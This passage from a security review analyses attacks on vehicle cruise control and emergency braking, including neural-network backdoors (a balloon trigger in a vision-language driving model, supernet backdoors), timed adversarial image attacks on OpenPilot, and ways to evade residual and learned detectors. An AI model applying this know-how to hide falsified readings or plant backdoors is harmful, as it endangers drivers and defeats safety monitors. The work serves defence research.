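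*Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents DRMGuard, a defence for networks that take images. DRMGuard trains a second network to make the suspect model give the same output for every image while altering the images as little as possible. If a very small alteration is enough, it flags the model as backdoored. Du, Liu and colleagues tested it on networks that estimate where a person is looking or how their head is turned.

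For each of four kinds of backdoor, DRMGuard found all ten affected models and wrongly flagged one of ten clean ones. Across four datasets, its accuracy ranged from 70 to 100%. Two detectors adapted from ones built for classifiers did much worse, and one was worse than guessing overall. Retraining with the reconstructed trigger reduced the error on triggered images by 79%. Ordinary retraining on clean images reduced it by 73%, so a developer with trustworthy data could remove much of the backdoor without finding the trigger.

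DRMGuard relies on the trigger always producing the same output. It would probably miss a backdoor that made a distance network overstate every gap by 30%, because the output would vary with the true gap. The attacker's target can also be a range. *Manipulating Head Pose Estimation Models* (Gulyás, 2025) counted any head angle within 10 degrees of straight ahead as a success. For a distance network, any gap beyond 80 m might serve the attacker equally well.

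### A model from a supplier

A carmaker that buys a trained network may never see its training data. *BadNets* (2017) showed, with a traffic-sign detector, that such a network can contain a backdoor. Driving models that process both images and language are also vulnerable. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024), a red balloon in the scene triggered sudden acceleration with a success rate of 92% and a false attack rate of 0.3%.

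Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025), in *VillainNet*, hid a backdoor in a supernet, a large network that contains up to 10^19 smaller ones that share parameters. A car could switch between these subnetworks as conditions change, for instance to a slower but more accurate one in a storm. Training a supernet can take more than a thousand GPU-hours, so companies often share trained ones.

Because the subnetworks share parameters, an ordinary backdoor spreads to nearly all of them, and a defender could find it by testing any one. VillainNet confines the backdoor to a chosen subnetwork with a training loss of roughly this form:

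loss = δ · (another subnetwork's error on the correct labels) + p · (target subnetwork's error on the attacker's label)

Here δ is the distance between the two subnetworks, from 0 to 1, and p sets the weight of the attack. The distance can be measured by structure, amount of computation or number of shared parameters. Training therefore pushes the most distant subnetworks hardest to keep their outputs correct.

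The attack succeeded about 99% of the time. A defender who tested subnetworks at random needed an average of 66 tries to find the backdoor, or 250 for the most precise version of the attack. An average of 66 implies that about 1.5% of subnetworks reveal the backdoor. For a 95% chance of finding it, the defender would need about 200 tries, or about 750 for the most precise version. That is a lot of testing but may be feasible, and a carmaker that knows which subnetworks its cars select could test those first.

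The paper's tests used image classifiers for traffic signs and everyday objects and did not involve a moving car. Georgia Tech's announcement describes attackers taking control of a self-driving taxi and threatening to crash it with passengers on board, but no experiment in the paper demonstrates this.

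## When does a false estimate become a collision?

A false gap or speed reading causes a crash only if it changes the car's motion for long enough while the safety margin is small. Most attack studies do not test this. The review *SoK* (2022) found that only 25.4% of the studies it covered measured the effect on the whole driving system. For camera-based object detection, the most studied target, the share was 7.4%. According to the review, an attack can fool a camera detector up to 98% of the time and still not affect the software that tracks objects from one image to the next. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that no earlier study of physical attacks that make detectors miss objects had run the complete driving system.

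### Prediction error and danger

The average size of the error doesn't show whether estimates are too high or too low. If the true gap is 36 m, estimates of 31 m and 41 m are both wrong by 5 m, but only the 41 m estimate weakens the follower's braking. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) makes the same point about planned paths: those that deviate from a human driver's path by similar amounts can be safe or create a severe collision risk.

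Open-loop scores also do not measure the consequences of a model's output, because the recorded traffic does not react to it. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven driving planners and found no significant correlation between a planner's distance from the recorded human path and its driving score in closed-loop simulation (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.43). Seven planners are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but UniAD had the smallest open-loop error of the seven and the second-lowest driving score. In staged encounters with a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle, UniAD collided in 89% of runs and another planner, VAD, in 93%, according to results cited in *LaWanle* (2026).

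Newer open-loop scores that check each planned path for collisions and progress agree more closely with closed-loop scores. One such score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score across eight planners. The collision check alone reached only 0.45. The closed-loop score also penalises slow driving, so neither correlation reflects safety alone.

Car-following models show the same mismatch. *NOVA* (2026) searched more than 10,000 candidate formulas for the one that best predicts the accelerations of about 3,000 drivers on American motorways. With closing speed positive when the gap shrinks, its basic result is:

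acceleration = −0.468 − 1.266 · tanh(Δv) + 0.194 · headway

The formula explained 29% of the variation in the drivers' accelerations, while the Intelligent Driver Model did worse than always guessing the average. But the formula can never brake harder than about 1.7 m/s², because tanh levels off at 1. A follower travelling at 30 m/s, 80 m behind a car travelling at 10 m/s, has to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more to avoid a crash. The formula would hit that car, whereas the Intelligent Driver Model would brake as hard as the tyres allow.

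A closed-loop test can understate risk if the simulated drivers are too careful. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) simulated followers behind a braking lead vehicle, and none collided under the default Intelligent Driver Model. The study needed a range of drivers, from timid to aggressive, to get a useful measure of risk. An attack study that finds no crashes may therefore have tested only a cautious follower.

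### How long a deception has to last

Suppose both cars travel at speed v, a gap s apart, and the lead vehicle brakes to a stop at rate b. A false reading keeps the follower at its old speed for τ seconds, after which it also brakes at rate b. The lead vehicle needs v²/(2b) to stop, and the follower needs v·τ + v²/(2b). The braking distances cancel, so the cars collide if

v·τ > s, or τ > s/v

If both cars start at the same speed and brake at the same rate, the follower can delay braking by up to its headway without a collision. At 30 m/s and a gap of 30 m, that is one second. If the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower manages only 6 m/s², the maximum delay falls to about 0.4 seconds.

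If the lead vehicle instead keeps a steady speed, the follower only has to remove the closing speed Δv, which takes Δv²/(2b) of the gap. The affordable delay is then

τ = s/Δv − Δv/(2b)

To cause a collision, the deception has to last for the time to collision (TTC) minus a small allowance for braking. A follower travelling at 30 m/s, 60 m behind a car travelling at 25 m/s, has a TTC of 12 seconds. If the follower can brake at 6 m/s², the allowance is 0.4 seconds, so the deception has to last about 11.6 seconds.

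| Situation (follower at 30 m/s, able to brake at 6 m/s²) | Affordable delay |
|---|---|
| 30 m behind a car at 30 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² | 1.0 s |
| 30 m behind a car at 30 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² | 0.4 s |
| 36 m behind a car at 27 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² | 0.7 s |
| 36 m behind a car at 27 m/s that holds its speed | 11.8 s |
| 60 m behind a car at 25 m/s that holds its speed | 11.6 s |
| The same, but the false reading makes the follower accelerate at 1 m/s² | 6.1 s |

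The third and fourth rows describe the same two cars at the same moment. An attacker who can wait for the lead vehicle to brake needs to deceive the follower for less than a second, compared with almost twelve seconds for one who cannot. The longer deception is also much harder to hide, because concealing a closing speed of 5 m/s for 11.6 seconds means the reported gap must be wrong by 58 m by the end, when the lead vehicle is only 2 m away. Making the follower accelerate shortens the time needed, but only if its driver has set a high enough cruising speed. In the last row the follower reaches 36 m/s (130 km/h).

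A slow model can also cause a delay. The slowed image detector described earlier took 3.2 seconds per image, which is longer than even a two-second headway.

### Delays along a line of cars

In *Traffic models with adversarial vehicle behaviour*, Groza applies the same limit to a line of cars with human drivers. The attacker either delays the brake lights of the car in front, so the driver behind reacts later, or falsifies the speedometer, so drivers travel faster than they think.

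In Groza's model the first car meets a stationary obstacle, and each driver brakes one reaction time after the driver ahead. Car number n has n gaps of room. It uses up n reaction times and one braking distance, so it crashes if

n · s < v²/(2μg) + n · v · τ

Here μ is the friction coefficient between tyres and road, which Groza sets to 0.7, and g is 9.8 m/s². At 130 km/h, the two-second rule gives a gap of 72 m, and a car covers 54 m of it during a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. Each car therefore has 18 m more room to brake than the one ahead. Braking to a stop takes 95 m, so the first five cars crash even without an attack.

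An extra delay of 0.4 seconds cuts the 18 m to less than 4 m, and more than 25 cars crash. At an extra 0.5 seconds, the reaction time equals the headway, and the number of collisions in the model has no limit. Two small falsifications together can do similar damage. At 90 km/h with a two-second headway, an extra 4.5 km/h and a delay of 0.1 seconds lead to 6 crashed cars, while an extra 13.5 km/h and 0.2 seconds lead to 53.

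The two-second rule leaves so little margin because it covers the driver's reaction but not the braking distance. It works when the obstacle is another braking car but, as Groza points out, fails when the obstacle is stationary. To allow for both delayed brake lights and a speedometer that is wrong by up to half, Groza recommends three seconds plus one more for every 25 km/h. At 108 km/h that comes to 7.3 seconds, or about 220 m. A lane could then carry fewer than 500 cars an hour, against about 1,800 at two seconds, so the recommendation is not practical on a busy motorway.

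The crash counts are probably upper bounds. *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) also describes delays adding up along a line of cars, but real drivers can often see brake lights several cars ahead. A stationary obstacle is also the harshest case. If the first car instead brakes like the others, every driver whose delay is shorter than the headway stops in time, however long the line.

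In *Cyberattacks on Adaptive Cruise Controls and Emergency Braking Systems*, Berdich and Groza found in simulation that emergency braking tolerates much less delay than steady following. They froze signals inside the car, replayed old ones or inserted random values. Freezing the cruise control's signals for half a second caused no crash, and it took a freeze of about 3.5 seconds to cause one. Random values caused crashes when they replaced 20% of the readings but not 10%.

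In an AEB test, a child ran out from between parked cars. In some runs, freezing a signal for half a second made the car hit the child at 16 to 17 km/h. Random values in 5% of the braking commands led to an impact at 30 km/h. The test involved a pedestrian, but the same reasoning applies to a lead vehicle, because AEB acts only when little time remains and even a short fault can use it up.

### Choosing the moment

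In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) used headway and closing speed to time CAP-Attack, which alters a neural cruise control's camera image around the lead vehicle. The attack starts only when the follower's headway is below a safe limit of two to three seconds and the follower is faster than the lead vehicle. Otherwise, an unwanted acceleration is not expected to cause a crash.

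Once active, the attack makes the reported gap shrink more slowly instead of maximising the reported distance, because a sudden jump would be easy to detect. It also penalises large pixel changes. The network processes an image every 50 milliseconds, so the attack reuses the previous image's pattern to save time.

The team tested the attack in CARLA with OpenPilot driving a simulated Honda Civic at 60 mph (97 km/h), starting 75 m behind the lead vehicle. In the four scenarios, the lead vehicle held 35 mph, held 50 mph, slowed from 50 to 35 mph, or sped up from 35 to 50 mph.

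They added three protections that earlier attack studies had mostly left out. A check limited the commanded acceleration to between −3.5 and 2 m/s². An automatic emergency braking (AEB) system warned the driver and then braked. A simulated driver noticed warnings, unexpected acceleration, an unsafe gap or a visibly altered camera display within 10 milliseconds, and braked hard 2.5 seconds later. The driver could override the cruise control, and AEB could override both.

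Three weaker attacks served as baselines. The first used random pixel changes, and the second used Auto-PGD limited to five steps per image. Both started at the same well-chosen moments as the full attack. The third used the full attack's pixel changes but began at a random time and lasted between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds. The table shows the share of each attack's 1,000 runs that ended in a collision.

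| Attack | No protections | Limits and driver; AEB off or using the altered images | Limits and driver; AEB with its own unaltered camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixel changes | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Auto-PGD | 53.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Full pixel changes, random timing | 3.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Full attack | 100% | 82.6% | 48.7% |

In the random-timing row, the effect of an attack's timing can't be separated from the effect of its length. None of those attacks lasted longer than 2.5 seconds, which is too short for most approaches to a car travelling at a steady speed.

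The 82.6% also depends on how observant the simulated driver is. By default, the driver took over if the pattern changed the pixels by more than 15% on average. With a threshold of 1%, the attack succeeded in 20.4% of runs, and with 0.5% it never did. The team also showed videos to 30 people sitting in a parked car. None would have taken over for the two subtlest versions of the pattern, but 80% would have for a printed truck pattern like the one described earlier.

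Altering the image was more effective than falsifying the acceleration command. With AEB on and sharing the cruise control's camera, a carefully limited false command caused a crash in 20.3% of runs. Replaying the commands that the image attack had produced raised this to 34.5%, still far below the image attack's 82.6%. A false image corrupts the AEB's distance estimate as well as the acceleration command, whereas a false command leaves that estimate correct.

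Closed-loop testing also changed the assessment of some simple defences. JPEG compression and coarser colours stopped the attack at certain settings, but at those settings the car got into dangerous situations even when there was no attack.

### The braking thresholds do not add up

The AEB results in the last column are less certain than the rest because the printed rules appear to contain an error. The AEB acts when the time to collision falls below a threshold that depends on the follower's speed v, in m/s.

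| Action | Printed threshold, in seconds | At 60 mph (26.8 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the driver | 2.5 + v/4.5 | 8.5 s |
| Brake at 90% | v/2.8 | 9.6 s |
| Brake at 95% | v/5.8 | 4.6 s |
| Brake fully | v/9.8 | 2.7 s |

With the first braking threshold printed as v/2.8, the car would brake before warning the driver at any speed above about 67 km/h. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, gives the threshold as v/3.8. At 60 mph that is 7.1 seconds, and the warning comes before the braking, so 2.8 is probably a misprint.

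The corrected rule does not fit the scenarios either. A car that starts 75 m behind a lead vehicle and closes at 25 mph has a TTC of 6.7 seconds, so under that rule the AEB should brake immediately, with or without an attack. The software that produced the results probably differed from the printed description in some other way.

The 48.7% is also surprising because an AEB with accurate readings that brakes fully at a TTC of 2.7 seconds should have ample time. A follower closing at 25 mph on a lead vehicle travelling at constant speed can avoid a collision by braking at 6 m/s² when the TTC is only 0.9 seconds. Zhou, Chen and colleagues say that the gradual changes in the car's motion delayed the AEB, but they do not explain why a system with unaltered images would wait so long.

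The follow-up's results fit the simple calculation better. It ran a newer version of OpenPilot in a different simulator at 50 mph and added errors of 10 to 38 m directly to the network's distance estimate. Without protections, all 120 runs ended in an accident. AEB prevented every accident when it had independent data, but only 19% when it used the false distance.

The simulated driver alone prevented 40% of the accidents. Shortening the driver's reaction time from 2.5 seconds to 1 second raised this only to 53%, so faster reactions helped less than a second source of data. OpenPilot crashed in 12 of 120 runs even without an attack, mostly when the lead vehicle suddenly braked to a stop.

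### A collision with a model car

Zhou, Chen and colleagues also tested the image attack on a Lexus running OpenPilot. With the car parked 10 to 50 m behind another vehicle, the attack added an average of 16.2 m to the estimated distance. In the simulations, errors above 10 m had led to sudden acceleration and a crash.

On the road, the average error across the four scenarios was 15.3 m. The test was open-loop, meaning the altered images went to a copy of the network while the car drove using the unaltered ones.

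For a closed-loop test, the team built a mock car from plastic pipe, attached a picture of a car's rear end to it and moved it with two remote-controlled robots. The Lexus approached from 50 m away with its cruise speed set to 28 mph (45 km/h). Without the attack, the Lexus slowed down and followed at about 5 mph. With the attack, it hit the mock car even though AEB was active. The warning came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before the impact, too late for a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react.

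Few studies have shown the complete chain from altered image to collision on a real car, as this one does. It is weaker evidence about AEB because plastic pipe reflects radar poorly, so a radar might have detected a real car sooner.

### Braking for nothing

A false reading can also make the follower brake unnecessarily, which endangers the vehicle behind. If both vehicles brake to a stop equally hard, the driver behind must react within the headway to avoid a collision. At 30 m/s, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react needs a gap of 75 m.

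False braking by the cruise control is less dangerous because its commands are limited. If the cruise control brakes at OpenPilot's limit of 3.5 m/s² and the driver behind brakes at 6 m/s² after the same 2.5-second delay, a gap of about 26 m is enough to avoid a collision. The Intelligent Driver Model's 6.1 m/s² response to the invented lead vehicle described earlier would exceed this limit, so the same false reading could do more harm through AEB, which can brake harder.

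Data on false braking without an attack are consistent with this difference. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), closed an investigation of 695,000 Tesla cars in June 2026. Drivers had reported sudden braking with cruise control engaged and no vehicle ahead, and the cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. After removing duplicates, the agency counted about 25,900 reports and identified no collisions. It concluded that the braking had not closed the gap to the vehicles behind enough to cause one.

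A rough calculation supports that conclusion. In the sharpest braking that fits the description, the Tesla loses 20 mph in one second. If the driver behind reacts after 2.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², the gap shrinks by about 25 m, which is a headway of 0.8 seconds at 30 m/s. Only a driver following closer than that would hit the Tesla. Many Tesla drivers also shortened the braking by pressing the accelerator to override it.

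The reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026, after software updates. Some of the data matched Tesla's switch from combined radar and camera to camera alone in mid-2021. NHTSA notes that closing the case does not mean it found no defect.

False braking by AEB has a worse record. In October 2025, NHTSA extended an investigation of about 250,000 Daimler trucks whose AEB may stop the truck for an object that is not in its way (NHTSA, 2025). Of 347 reports, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. Daimler says the vast majority of false activations are very short and slow the truck by about 5 mph. An earlier NHTSA investigation concerned AEB on the Nissan Rogue, for which Claims Journal (2019) reported more than 840 complaints, 14 crashes and five injuries.

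Truck operators may report only the serious cases, so the share of reports that involve a crash is not a crash rate. But the contrast with Tesla's 25,900 reports and no identified collisions is large and is consistent with the difference in braking force.

Cruise control can also endanger the vehicle behind even when its readings are correct. In the follow-up simulation, OpenPilot approached a slower car without any attack and braked suddenly from 21.7 to 9.6 m/s in 4.7 seconds. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) points out that ACC and AEB designs typically consider only the vehicle ahead. Such a system brakes the same way for a false lead vehicle whether the road behind is empty or a truck is following 15 m back.

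## Can an attack be detected and the true state recovered while driving?

In the table of tolerable delays above, a deception had to last between 0.4 and 11.8 seconds to make a crash unavoidable. A detector that reacts sooner can help, but only if the car then has a better estimate of the gap.

Detectors compare a reading with a value from another source, such as the laws of motion, a second sensor or a learned model of normal driving, and raise an alarm if the two differ too much. An attacker who can also influence the other value can keep the difference small.

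### Checking a reading against a prediction

The simplest physics check compares each reading with the one before it. Berdich and Groza recommend running this check in the software that uses the signal, because a general detector on the vehicle network may lack the information needed to judge which values are plausible for braking or cruise control. If a value changes implausibly fast, the software can replace it with an older value or one from another source.

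A Kalman filter allows a finer comparison. It predicts each reading from its current estimate, then moves the estimate part of the way toward the actual reading. The difference between the reading and the prediction is the residual, which in normal driving is only noise around zero. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) describes the most common test of the residual, the chi-squared detector:

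z = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r, with an alarm if z > α

Here r is the list of residuals, Σ describes how much they normally vary, and α is the threshold. For two independent readings, such as gap and closing speed, z is the sum of the squares of the two residuals, each measured in standard deviations.

If the noise follows a normal distribution, the threshold α determines the false-alarm rate exactly. When each check combines two measurements, the share of normal checks that raise an alarm is e^(−α/2). A threshold of 9.2 gives 1%, which at 20 checks per second means a false alarm every five seconds. Limiting false alarms to one in 1,000 hours requires a threshold of about 36, but an attacker can then shift a measurement by about six standard deviations, instead of three, without raising an alarm.

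*Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) points out that this test may miss attacks that stay within its limits. The paper's detector instead checks the signs of the residuals. Without an attack, residuals are positive about as often as negative, so a long run of positive residuals is suspicious even if each one is small.

### Why a slow falsification passes

The filter's prediction comes from earlier readings, which the attacker may have falsified too. Suppose the follower's true speed is steady, and a filter for that speed receives ten readings per second and moves its estimate a fifth of the way toward each one. A sudden false jump of 5 m/s produces a residual (the reading minus the prediction) of 5 m/s, which should raise an alarm. If the attacker instead increases the error by 0.05 m/s with each reading, the residual never exceeds 0.25 m/s. After ten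 seconds the reading is wrong by 5 m/s and the estimate by 4.8 m/s. A check for residuals that keep the same sign could catch the slow rise, but if the attacker then holds the error constant, the residual fades back to zero.

Ma and colleagues used this weakness in the attack on forward collision warning described earlier.

Ben Othmane, Konapalli and Mareedu (2026), in *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested the same weakness in ACC. Their controller tries to keep this gap:

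desired gap = h · v + v²/(2a)

where h is a reaction time of 1.5 to 2.5 seconds and a is a comfortable braking rate of 3.4 m/s². A Kalman filter estimates the follower's own speed v, and the attacker falsifies that speed. If the filter moves a fifth of the way toward each reading, a single false reading has to be 10 m/s too high to raise the estimate by 2 m/s. A sustained error only has to be slightly above 2 m/s to have the same effect.

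In one simulation, the attacker added a constant error to the speed readings for a period, and the run ended in a collision. When a detector flagged the attack and the controller switched to braking, the gap grew and there was no collision.

The collision is hard to explain from the printed formulas. The false speed was too high, which lengthens the desired gap and should make the car fall back. The gap did widen at first but then collapsed, possibly because the controller also reacts to accumulated past error, which can make it overshoot. The simulation therefore supports the claim that a filter lets a sustained error through, but is weaker evidence about how such an error causes a crash. Berdich and Groza found that random false values for the car's own speed caused no ACC collision, even when they replaced half of the readings.

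Ben Othmane and colleagues also prove that the car cannot hit the lead vehicle if the detector raises its alarm within the reaction time h, because the desired gap includes enough distance to allow for the delay and then brake to a stop. The proof assumes an error-free detector, a starting gap at least as large as the desired one, and a follower that does not speed up before the alarm. At 30 m/s, with h set to 1.5 seconds, the desired gap is 177 m, a headway of almost six seconds. The proof does not cover the follower in the running example, which is 36 m behind, or any attack that makes the car accelerate before the alarm.

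They also varied the detector's accuracy from 0.1 to 1.0. The time until a crash rose with accuracy, most clearly above about 0.95. Reported accuracies for published detectors are commonly 0.97 to 0.99, but the test sets may be easier to classify than an attack designed to avoid detection.

### Learning what normal driving looks like

A detector can also learn from recordings of normal driving, without examples of attacks. *Detecting stealthy cyberattacks on adaptive cruise control vehicles* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2023) uses a generative adversarial network (GAN) to do this. A GAN has a generator, which turns random numbers into artificial examples, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. The two train against each other until the generator's output looks real. Here the examples were short sequences of a car's speed, gap and acceleration.

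To check a new sequence, the detector searches for the most similar one that the generator can produce. It then computes

loss = (1 − λ) · (difference between the sequences) + λ · (difference between their features in the discriminator)

where λ sets the weight of the two parts. A high loss means that the generator, which learned only normal driving, cannot reproduce the sequence. The alarm threshold comes from a separate set of normal sequences.

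The data came from a simulated ring road with 20 cars, some or all of which used ACC. Half of the ACC cars were under one of three attacks. The attacks added random noise to the acceleration command, added random noise to the gap and closing speed readings, or delayed those readings by one second.

In the results table, precision is the share of alarms that were real attacks, and recall is the share of attacks that raised an alarm. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

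| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Normal sequences that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, 2-second sequences | 86% | 0.78 | 1.00 | about 28% |
| GAN, 6-second sequences | 91% | 0.85 | 1.00 | about 18% |
| GAN, 8-second sequences, false sensor data | 84% | 0.75 | 1.00 | about 32% |
| Earlier GAN with a recurrent network | 66–75% | 0.62–0.67 | 0.80–1.00 | about 50% |
| Autoencoder | 61% | 0.56 | 1.00 | about 78% |

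For most sequence lengths, the GAN's scores are identical for all three attacks, probably because the test used the same normal driving sequences for each one. The detector caught practically every attack, so its mistakes were false alarms on those sequences.

The false alarms are the main problem. With separate two-second sequences, a car that is not under attack would get an alarm about every seven seconds, which is far too often to use the alarms to trigger braking.

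The perfect recall is also weak evidence that the detector would catch a careful attacker. Random noise of several metres in the gap makes a car accelerate and brake erratically, which is easy to notice. Wang, a co-author of the study, later criticised earlier research for using constant or random attacks, which may even benefit the attacked vehicle. The journal version's title, *Detecting Subtle Cyberattacks on Adaptive Cruise Control Vehicles*, uses "subtle" instead of "stealthy". The simulated detector also apparently received the car's true gap, which a real car would not have while its gap sensor was under attack.

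The same four researchers returned to the problem in a conference paper, *Can cyberattacks on adaptive cruise control vehicles be effectively detected?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024). On the 2023 figures, detection is effective for noisy attacks if somebody reviews the alarms later, but not if the car has to act on each alarm.

Another approach combines a learned model with a physical or behavioural one. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security Defense of Transportation Networks against Cyberattacks*, argue that purely learned detectors struggle to tell attacks from normal variation in driving, while purely physical models are too rigid. They combined a recurrent network with a model that treats a lane change as a game between two drivers. The combined model detected falsified lane changes in American motorway recordings with simulated attacks. They did not test car following.

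### Bounds on rational driving

*TRACER* (October 2026) is the most complete attempt so far to detect an attack on ACC and recover from it. Its trigger uses the rational driving constraints introduced earlier, which are rules for how a car's acceleration should respond to the gap, the closing speed and its own speed.

*TRACER* turns each of these rules into a number, the change in acceleration per unit of change in the gap, the relative speed or the car's own speed. It calculates all three with the Intelligent Driver Model, fitted to recordings of production cars with ACC. For the gap, with the symbols used earlier, the formula is

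response to gap = 2 · a · (s*)² / s³

With *TRACER*'s settings, a car following steadily at 25 m/s keeps a gap of 34 m, and its acceleration response to the gap is 0.069 m/s² per metre. This response is inversely proportional to the cube of the gap, so a gap reading that is 10% too short raises it by 37%.

The bounds for each response are fixed at the lowest and highest values recorded in simulated traffic without attacks. While the car drives, *TRACER* calculates the three responses from the current readings and starts the recovery if any of them is out of bounds. This is stricter than checking only that each response has the right direction, a check that Wang's stealthy attacks are designed to pass.

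### Recovering the gap

When the trigger fires, a recurrent network estimates the true gap, speed and relative speed from the last eight sets of readings. It learned to do this by removing random noise added to clean data. A second network then chooses the follower's next speed.

The second network learned by imitation, with a discriminator that tried to tell its driving from that of an unattacked car. The designers trained a clean branch on clean data and a noisy branch on data with small random errors. They then adjusted the noisy branch against the clean branch's discriminator, so that it would drive normally but still tolerate false readings. *TRACER* uses this adjusted branch.

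*On the Security of Networked Control Systems in Smart Vehicle* (Farivar, Sayad Haghighi and colleagues, 2020) already described a design with a substitute controller that took over after an alarm. *TRACER* also explicitly attempts to reconstruct the readings.

The recovery test used a 300 m ring road with five human-driven cars and one ACC car, which was attacked for 30 seconds. The trigger test used ten attacks of each kind, with one or two ACC cars. The table gives the average time until the trigger fired and the average gap error during recovery. The last column shows the lowest error among six older methods.

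| Attack | What it changes | Time to trigger | Gap error, *TRACER* | Gap error, best older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious acceleration | Adds random noise to the acceleration command | under 0.1 s | 0.29 m | 0.29 m |
| Blinding | Substitutes the gap and speed of a car farther ahead | under 0.1 s | 0.21 m | 0.77 m |
| False data injection | Adds random noise to the gap and relative speed | under 0.1 s | 0.41 m | 0.41 m |
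| Phantom | Substitutes another car's gap and relative speed | under 0.1 s | 0.28 m | 0.35 m |
| Mixed | Does the same, with a delay | under 0.1 s | 0.25 m | 0.27 m |
| Fixed speed | Freezes the car's reading of its own speed | 8.7 s | 0.32 m | 0.35 m |

The trigger fired in all 60 attacks. The recovered car's smallest gap was always within 0.3 m of the unattacked car's 33.4 m. *TRACER* was clearly better than the best older method only against the blinding attack. Against the other attacks, the differences were at most 7 cm, less than the variation between runs. Its advantage is that it did well against every attack, which no single older method did.

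Both branches seem to improve accuracy. In the mixed attack, the average gap error was 0.25 m for the full method, 0.65 m with only the clean branch, 1.10 m with only the noisy branch, and 1.32 m with one branch trained on both kinds of data. The phantom attack comparison is doubtful, because the clean branch's six figures are identical to those of an older method, H-GAIL.

After choosing a new speed, the recovery method in *TRACER* uses the lead vehicle's actual speed to update its estimate of the gap. That speed is available in simulation, but in four of the six attacks the car's information about the lead vehicle is false or delayed, so a real car would need another source, such as an unaffected sensor. The small gap errors may depend on having the true speed.

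The designers acknowledge that they have tested *TRACER* only in simulation, against attacks they defined in advance. They have not yet tested it on real cars, against unfamiliar attacks or against coordinated attacks on several vehicles. They also acknowledge that the bounds only trigger the recovery and do not constrain what the recovery network does.

### Could an attacker stay inside the bounds?

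The fixed-speed attack suggests that an attacker could delay recovery. It took 8.7 seconds to trigger the recovery because a frozen speed is almost correct at first. The trigger fired only after the difference between the true and frozen speeds had changed the gap, which the car still measured correctly.

An attacker who froze the gap and relative speed as well would remove that clue. Suppose the car follows steadily at 25 m/s with a gap of 34 m, and the attacker keeps reporting these values and a closing speed of zero. All three responses stay within bounds, however close the cars get. The readings agree with each other and with the laws of motion, so neither a comparison of successive readings nor the residual check would detect the attack. If the lead vehicle then brakes, the follower can delay braking by only about 1.4 seconds without colliding. *TRACER* does not test this attack. An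 independent measurement of the gap would expose it.

The designers set the bounds from a simulation in which the unattacked car's gap stayed close to 34 m during the attack period. Normal driving varies much more. If the lead vehicle slows by 3 m/s, the response to the gap rises from 0.069 to about 0.125 m/s² per metre, which may already be out of bounds. The paper does not report how often the trigger fires without an attack. Wider bounds would reduce false triggers on a real road but would also let larger falsifications through, even if the attacker does not freeze everything.

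*Attack-Resilient Design for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2023) assumes that the attacker knows the vehicle model and the alarm, and falsifies radar readings without triggering the alarm. The method calculates a region containing every state that such an attacker could force on a car in a platoon, then designs the filter, detector and controller together to limit the damage. This region is more useful to engineers than a detection rate because it describes the worst that a hidden attack can do. A similar calculation for *TRACER* would show how much its bounds protect against an attacker who knows them.

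### Attacking the detector itself

A learned detector is itself a neural network or similar model, so adversarial examples can fool it. (The earlier section on training data covers poisoned detectors.) Hossain and Moriano (2026), in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, tested five detectors for the in-vehicle network on more than 3.5 hours of messages from a real car on a test stand, including recorded attacks. One detector is a small neural network, and the other four are based on decision trees. Each judges one message at a time from its eight bytes of data.

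The attacks altered each byte, which ranges from 0 to 255, by at most 1 or at most 5. The changes were calculated from the neural network's gradient and reused against the tree-based detectors. Making normal messages look malicious hardly worked, with at most 1.8% raising a false alarm. Making malicious messages look normal was much easier, especially with PGD.

The table shows the percentage of malicious messages that each detector missed. In the speedometer attack, the false messages report the maximum speed. The figures for unaltered messages are calculated from the paper's counts, and the altered messages are only part of the same data, so small differences mean little.

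| Detector | Speedometer, unaltered | Speedometer, PGD up to 5 | Reverse light on, unaltered | Reverse light on, PGD up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 3% | 45% | 2% | 95% |
| Random forest | 3% | 53% | 2% | 93% |
| Extra trees | 3% | 19% | 2% | 50% |
| XGBoost | 3% | 50% | 2% | 93% |
| Neural network | 25% | 21% | 11% | 46% |

Hossain and Moriano conclude that extra trees, a method that averages many randomised decision trees, is the most robust detector and that the neural network can fail completely. The evidence for complete failure is weak. It occurred on false engine-temperature messages, where the test had only six altered messages and the network had already missed all 88 unaltered ones. In the table, the neural network does about as well as extra trees under attack, although it misses far more unaltered messages. The comparison also favours the tree-based detectors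 because the attack was designed for the neural network.

The attacker in this test needs access to the car's network and full knowledge of the neural network. Changing the bytes may also change what a message means, and the test did not check whether the altered messages would still affect the car as intended. Even so, a detector that misses 3% of attacks on recorded data can miss half of them once an attacker adapts.

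### Late alarms and false alarms

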